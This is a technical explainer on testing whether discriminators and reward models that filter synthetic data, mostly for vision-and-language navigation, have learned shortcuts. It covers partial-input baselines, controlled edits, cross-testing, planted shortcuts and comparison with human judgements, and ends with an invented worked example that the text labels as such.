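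But if the expert's final answer is available, a developer could reward correct answers directly. Fanconi and colleagues tried this too, and it did better than the discriminator in all nine combinations. The discriminator, though, can also score solutions to new questions that nobody has the answer to. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 attempts, it beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings.

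Cai and colleagues found a similar gap on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder maths problems. For poetry, the table gives the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human poet's original.

| Task | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Reward for correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
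| Countdown, 1.5B model | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B model | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B model | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO's critic compares only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. A final answer in maths may be as short as "y = x", which leaves little room for style, so the answer that resembles the expert's is usually correct. This probably helps explain why RARO came fairly close to the direct reward.

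A poem has far more features to imitate, and training was less stable. The policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, as did the scores on held-out prompts, although the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues say it is still unclear when such swings reflect several equally good styles and when they reflect a fault in training. They also found it hard to reduce the critic's preferences to clear criteria, and the critic could favour very different answers at different points in training.

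## How can one tell that a discriminator has learned a shortcut?

A high AUC doesn't show which features a discriminator uses, but several tests can help identify them. The easiest to run need only the trained discriminator and existing data, while others need new negatives, a second model or people's time.

### Scores on known-good examples

The first test is to score examples that are known to be good and see whether the averages make sense. With Huang and colleagues' best discriminator, human instructions averaged 0.679 in familiar houses but only 0.382 in new ones, below the speaker's 0.501. That is a warning for anyone who wants to use a fixed threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, the average equals the share of examples that pass the filter, averaged over all possible thresholds $t$:

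$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \int_0^1 P(s > t)\,dt$$

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 speaker instructions with 1,000 human instructions from new houses and picks a threshold at random. On average, the filter would keep 501 speaker instructions and 382 human ones, even though people find the human instructions much easier to follow.

If a bedroom looks unlike any bedroom in the training houses, the word "bedroom" may match it only weakly, and the worst-matched word affects the score most. Huang and colleagues note that the discriminator still separates real pairs from altered ones reasonably well in new houses. However, scores from different houses aren't comparable. A developer could instead rank each pair against altered versions of the same path, which would cancel any effect that lowers all the scores in a house equally.

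It also helps to read individual examples with extreme scores. One human instruction from a familiar house scored 0.014. The instruction was to stop at a hanging basket chair that is hardly visible in the photograph, which plausibly explains the low score.

A discriminator can have learned a shortcut even if its average scores look sensible. One that checked only the ends of a path would give human pairs high scores, because their ends usually fit.

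### Word-by-location maps

Some discriminators compute intermediate values that people can inspect. Huang and colleagues plotted the similarity matrix for a path with six locations and an instruction that begins by going out through a door and ends in a bedroom. For the discriminator trained on all three kinds of negative, the high values formed a rough diagonal, with earlier words matching earlier locations, and "Exit the door" matched a location with a door. The matrix for the discriminator trained only on substituted paths showed no clear pattern, except perhaps near the end of the path.

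This fits the explanation that the second model relied on the ends, but it is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues show only one instruction, and their follow-up paper uses the same one. Each vector can also contain information from the rest of its sequence, so a high value for "bedroom" at the last location doesn't prove that the model recognised a bedroom. It could have learned that late words go with late locations, which would produce a diagonal for any instruction and any path. Shuffling the photographs would test this, because the high values would move with the rooms if the model were using their content.

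*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) warns that many interpretation methods replace a complex model with a simpler approximation, which can behave differently. A similarity matrix avoids that problem because the discriminator computes its score directly from the matrix, but it is hard to know what each value means.

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested whether navigation agents match the words in an instruction to objects in photographs. They covered up the objects that the instruction mentioned, which should badly hurt an agent that does this. Success on R2R fell by 5% to 24%, depending on the agent, but it also fell by 3% to 19% when they covered the same number of random objects. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubted claims that agents match words to objects. An agent may still have recognised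 a bathroom without its sink, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents ignored what the rooms looked like.

### Cross-testing

Cross-testing means training a discriminator on one kind of negative and testing it on another. It requires new negatives but no new labels. Huang and colleagues used it and found that AUC fell from 83% on substituted paths to 64.5% on shuffles and random walks.

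A larger example comes from reward models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers to score a language model's output. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of answers to questions about images. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the same dataset and 68.1% on the other datasets. The worst case was POVID, a dataset whose bad answers are good answers with false details inserted. The model trained on it scored 100% on new POVID examples but as low as 47.8% on the other datasets, which is worse than guessing.

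As with the summary classifiers, a sharp drop could have a simpler explanation than a shortcut. A small drop doesn't rule out a shortcut, because both kinds of negative may contain the same trace.

An evaluation should report a separate result for each kind of error, because an average can hide opposite outcomes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied models that read the log of a failed AI agent and identify the step that caused the failure. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 50.3%, the same as a simple classifier that read each step in isolation.

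| Type of failure | Simple classifier | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors inserted by researchers | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Agents' own errors | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The tie exists only because about two thirds of the failures were inserted. Task type may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the agentic failures were natural. On agentic tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on inserted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

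### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model trained from scratch on only part of each example, such as the caption without the image. If it does well, that part alone gives away the answer, as happened with the text-only models on caption benchmarks.

Which part to hide depends on how the negatives were made. Huang and colleagues altered only the paths, so a model that sees only the instructions can't beat chance on their data, but one that sees only the paths might. For negatives with altered instructions, the instruction-only model is the important test.

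Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, used this method on two navigation agents. They replaced all the visual features with zeros in both training and testing, so the agents knew which directions they could move in but not what anything looked like. They tried two training methods. In one, the agent followed its own choices, and in the other it followed the correct route. The table shows success rates.

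| Agent and training route | Familiar houses, with vision | Familiar houses, without | New houses, with vision | New houses, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker-Follower, own choices | 53.3% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Speaker-Follower, correct route | 40.4% | 34.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-Monitoring, own choices | 62.8% | 36.1% | 40.5% | 39.7% |
| Self-Monitoring, correct route | 44.0% | 34.3% | 32.8% | 32.2% |

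Vision helped every agent in familiar houses. In new houses, the Speaker-Follower agent did better without it, and the Self-Monitoring agent did about equally well either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned what particular objects in the 61 training houses looked like. Agents without vision could still do fairly well because a building's layout limits where they can go. For example, an agent told to turn left at the couch doesn't need to see it if there is only one left turn.

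The visual features were still of some use in new houses. Combining a Self-Monitoring agent that had vision with one that didn't gave a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 43.5% for two agents with vision and 41.0% for two without.

A partial-input baseline shows whether the data allows a shortcut, but not whether a model trained on the full input uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this gap. One way to narrow it is to train a model on the full input, then hide part of that input at test time. Li and colleagues ran both tests on reward models. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered average accuracy on familiar datasets by only 1.2 points, so the text was enough to predict most of the answers. Removing them only at test time lowered it by 2.8 points, so the models trained with images relied on them very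 little.

Li and colleagues also split unfamiliar test examples by whether the text-only model got them right. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap would exist without a shortcut, because difficult examples tend to be difficult for both models, but a gap this large suggests that the full model based its decisions mostly on text.

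Hiding part of the input can hurt a model just because the input looks strange, so the test needs a control. Zhu and colleagues removed the nouns from instructions for outdoor navigation, and one agent's completion rate fell by 36%. Removing the same number of random words lowered the rate by 55%, so the first result doesn't show that the agent relied on the names of objects. Removing direction words, however, lowered the rate by 90%, compared with 23% for random words.

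Data can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline scores at chance. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. Given the noun "camera", the model correctly classified "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in the training data often smile at cameras, a clue that neither sentence contains alone.

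### Controlled edits

The most direct test is to change one thing in a pair and measure how the score responds. The score should stay about the same if we change the suspected shortcut but keep the pair correct, and it should drop if we break the intended match but keep the shortcut. For example, if we suspect that a navigation discriminator uses only the ends of a path, we can replace the middle rooms, leave the ends alone, and check whether the score drops.

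Xu and Gao used the first kind of edit on a benchmark with an accidental shortcut. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each log of the agent ALFAgent. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs were 99.7% to 100% accurate, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1, which was not trained on them.

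Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, leaving the error where it was.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the logs (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the logs (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training on the logs | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |
| Classifier that reads each step in isolation | 9.0 |

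The isolated-step classifier had no information about where the reasoning stopped, so its 9-point fall estimates the effect of the added text alone. The much larger falls in the first two rows are strong evidence of a shortcut.

However, at most 8.4% of the trained models' answers that had been at the old stopping point moved to the new last step. A test that only checked whether answers followed the cue would have missed the dependence. The wording of the edit also mattered. Adding the same generic sentence to every empty step separated the trained and untrained models less clearly.

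An edit can also fail to remove the cue. Xu and Gao reworded the faulty step to see whether GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on its phrasing, and the models' accuracy barely changed. But the isolated-step classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 reworded logs, so most of the wording cue had survived. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would do without it.

An edit meant to break the match must actually make the text wrong. Gandhi and colleagues discard a replacement word if it means the same as the original or names something already in the scene. A navigation test needs a similar check, because changing "kitchen" to "hallway" may leave an instruction correct if the path also ends beside a hallway.

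Removing part of a discriminator's input can give different results from altering it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models for maths solutions. Using one to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the researchers removed the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%, which suggests that the model hardly used the question. Yet its scores changed more when they supplied the wrong question or altered the numbers in the right one than when they removed the question.

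Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem. But a solution usually repeats the important numbers, so removing the question may take away little information, while altering it creates a contradiction that the model can detect. For a filter meant to find mismatches, altered questions are therefore a better test than missing ones.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

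Controlled edits require a guess about what the shortcut might be. Recent methods use language models to suggest candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this in three stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes short programs that detect possible cues, such as the word "never" or a very long answer.
2. Statistical tests keep the cues that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
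3. A second language model edits examples to remove a cue without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

On a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the first two stages found ten cues. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model used one cue that had an odds ratio of about 10 with its label, so a strong association in the data does not prove that a model learned it.

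Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to RewardBench2, a set of better and worse answers for testing reward models. Length and formatting predicted the worse answer on one group of tasks, and headings predicted the label on factual questions. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with 100% precision. They didn't test a reward model on these patterns, so the results only show that the benchmark contains them.

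The method misses cues that can't be written as a short program, such as subtle differences in style. Its edits may also change more than the cue. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's decisions instead. It proposes reasons the model preferred one answer to another, tests them on edited answers, and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs, it found six likely biases in one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Additional training data created using such biases improved three reward models' performance on two tests of bias.

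A known bias can still be hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five recent reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user, and that they favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. A simple correction to the reward model's internal values worked for length, but not for style or agreement. Style bias is particularly worrying in a filter for synthetic data, because it could raise or lower the score of every example from the same generator.

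Another way to search for shortcuts is to train a generator against a frozen copy of the discriminator. Generative Adversarial Distillation found the discriminator's preference for very long answers this way. This method needs far more computing than an edit, and it finds only shortcuts that the generator can learn to exploit.

### Planted shortcuts

Any of these tests can miss a shortcut. To find out which kinds of shortcut a test can detect, a developer can plant one in a copy of the training data, train a discriminator on that copy, and run the test on that discriminator.

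Feng and colleagues built two datasets with planted shortcuts from SNLI. In the first, they replaced the first sentence of each pair with the name of the correct label. They used every second sentence three times, once with each label, so a model that saw only the second sentence had to guess, while a model that saw both could read the label from the first. A baseline that used only the first sentence would detect this shortcut, so in the second dataset they put a code word in each sentence. Each code word appeared with all three labels, but the two together identified the label. A baseline that sees only one of the sentences fails on this dataset, but a model that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

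In a navigation version, the developer could add the word "now" to half of the instructions and slightly brighten the photographs on half of the paths, so that real pairs have both changes or neither and negatives have exactly one. Neither change alone predicts the label, so instruction-only and path-only models would miss the shortcut. A controlled edit should catch it, because adding "now" to a correct pair with neither change would sharply lower the discriminator's score.

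A planted shortcut should be about as strong as the ones the developer is worried about, because a test that finds a perfect cue may still miss a partial one. A case where the test should find nothing is also useful. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their method on film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label for a legitimate reason. Removing those words while keeping the reviews positive barely changed the classifier's predictions, and the method correctly reported no shortcuts. That check used one model and one training run.

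### Agreement with people

The test that takes the most work compares the discriminator's scores with people's judgements of the data it will filter. Zhao and colleagues collected 11,886 attempts to follow navigation instructions, which is about 165 hours of work at their reported average times. A smaller test, with three people trying each of 200 speaker instructions, would take about seven hours.

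They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.25 means the discriminator picks the better of two instructions 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table gives 90% confidence intervals for their best discriminator.

| What it ranked | People's success | Success, penalising detours | People's quality ratings |
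| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single instructions from speaker models | 0.22 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Single instructions from all sources | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Nine sources, using average scores | −0.17 to 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

For single instructions, agreement on success was weaker when the ranking included the human, template and deliberately damaged instructions, even though they made quality vary more.

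When whole sources were compared, the discriminator couldn't reliably tell which one people would follow best. The interval for its agreement with people's success runs from slight disagreement to fairly strong agreement. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in style, because the templates and damaged instructions were unlike the R2R instructions the discriminator had trained on. Nine sources also provide only 36 pairs to compare, which makes any estimate imprecise.

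SPICE, which compares instructions with human-written ones, had the opposite pattern. Its correlation with detour-penalised success was 0.44 to 0.78 for whole sources but only 0.03 to 0.06 for single instructions. The discriminator would therefore be better for filtering one speaker's output, and SPICE for choosing between speakers if human references are available.

People's ratings of instructions can also disagree with how often they reach the goal. In the trial, people rated human instructions with swapped objects 3.33 out of 5 and those from Fried's speaker 3.64. Yet they reached the goal more often with the swapped instructions, probably because they noticed the obvious mistakes and used the remaining clues to recover. Which measure to use therefore depends on the purpose of the filter.

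Human labels can show that a discriminator fails on real outputs even though it scores well on rule-made tests, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' basic version. They don't show why it fails, so tests that don't need human labels are still necessary.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer has trained a navigation filter using only substituted paths as negatives, and its AUC on new substituted paths is 95%. The table gives invented results for the other tests, and the last column describes a different result and what it would have meant.

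| Test | Result | Conclusion | If the result had been different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of human pairs | 0.90 in familiar houses, 0.89 in new ones | Unfamiliar rooms aren't lowering the scores | 0.90 and 0.45: don't use one threshold for all houses |
| Cross-test on shuffled middles | AUC of 51% | The filter can't detect a wrong order | 90%: it can detect this error, though perhaps from a trace in the path |
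| Instruction-only and path-only models | AUC of 50% for both | Neither part alone gives away the label | 85% for path-only: the wrong paths contain a trace |
| Reword the instruction, same meaning | Score goes from 0.95 to 0.94 | Harmless edits don't matter | 0.95 to 0.50: the filter may treat any edit as an error |
| Replace the middle rooms, keep the ends | 0.95 to 0.94 | The filter ignores the middle | 0.95 to 0.30: it uses the middle rooms but not their order |
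| Replace the ends, keep the middle | 0.95 to 0.06 | The ends determine the score | 0.95 to 0.90: look for another shortcut |
| Correlation with people's success on speaker instructions | 0.02 | The filter is almost useless for this data | 0.25: it is still of some use for ranking |

The cross-test alone can't show whether the filter ignores the middle rooms or uses them but misses subtle changes in their order. Replacing those rooms entirely shows that it ignores them. The partial-input models rule out a trace in the instruction or path alone, so the filter must be comparing the two, but only at the ends.

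These scores almost match those of the ends-only model in the earlier two-feature example, so the filter has missed something it could have learned from its training data. But better training on the same data wouldn't be enough, because even the ideal discriminator in that example passed a pair with a wrong middle.

The developer should therefore add negatives with wrong middles and keep the substituted paths, which helped Huang and colleagues' discriminator learn. The next round of edits should change the middle in a way that the new negatives don't, because learning to detect one kind of error often doesn't help a discriminator detect another.
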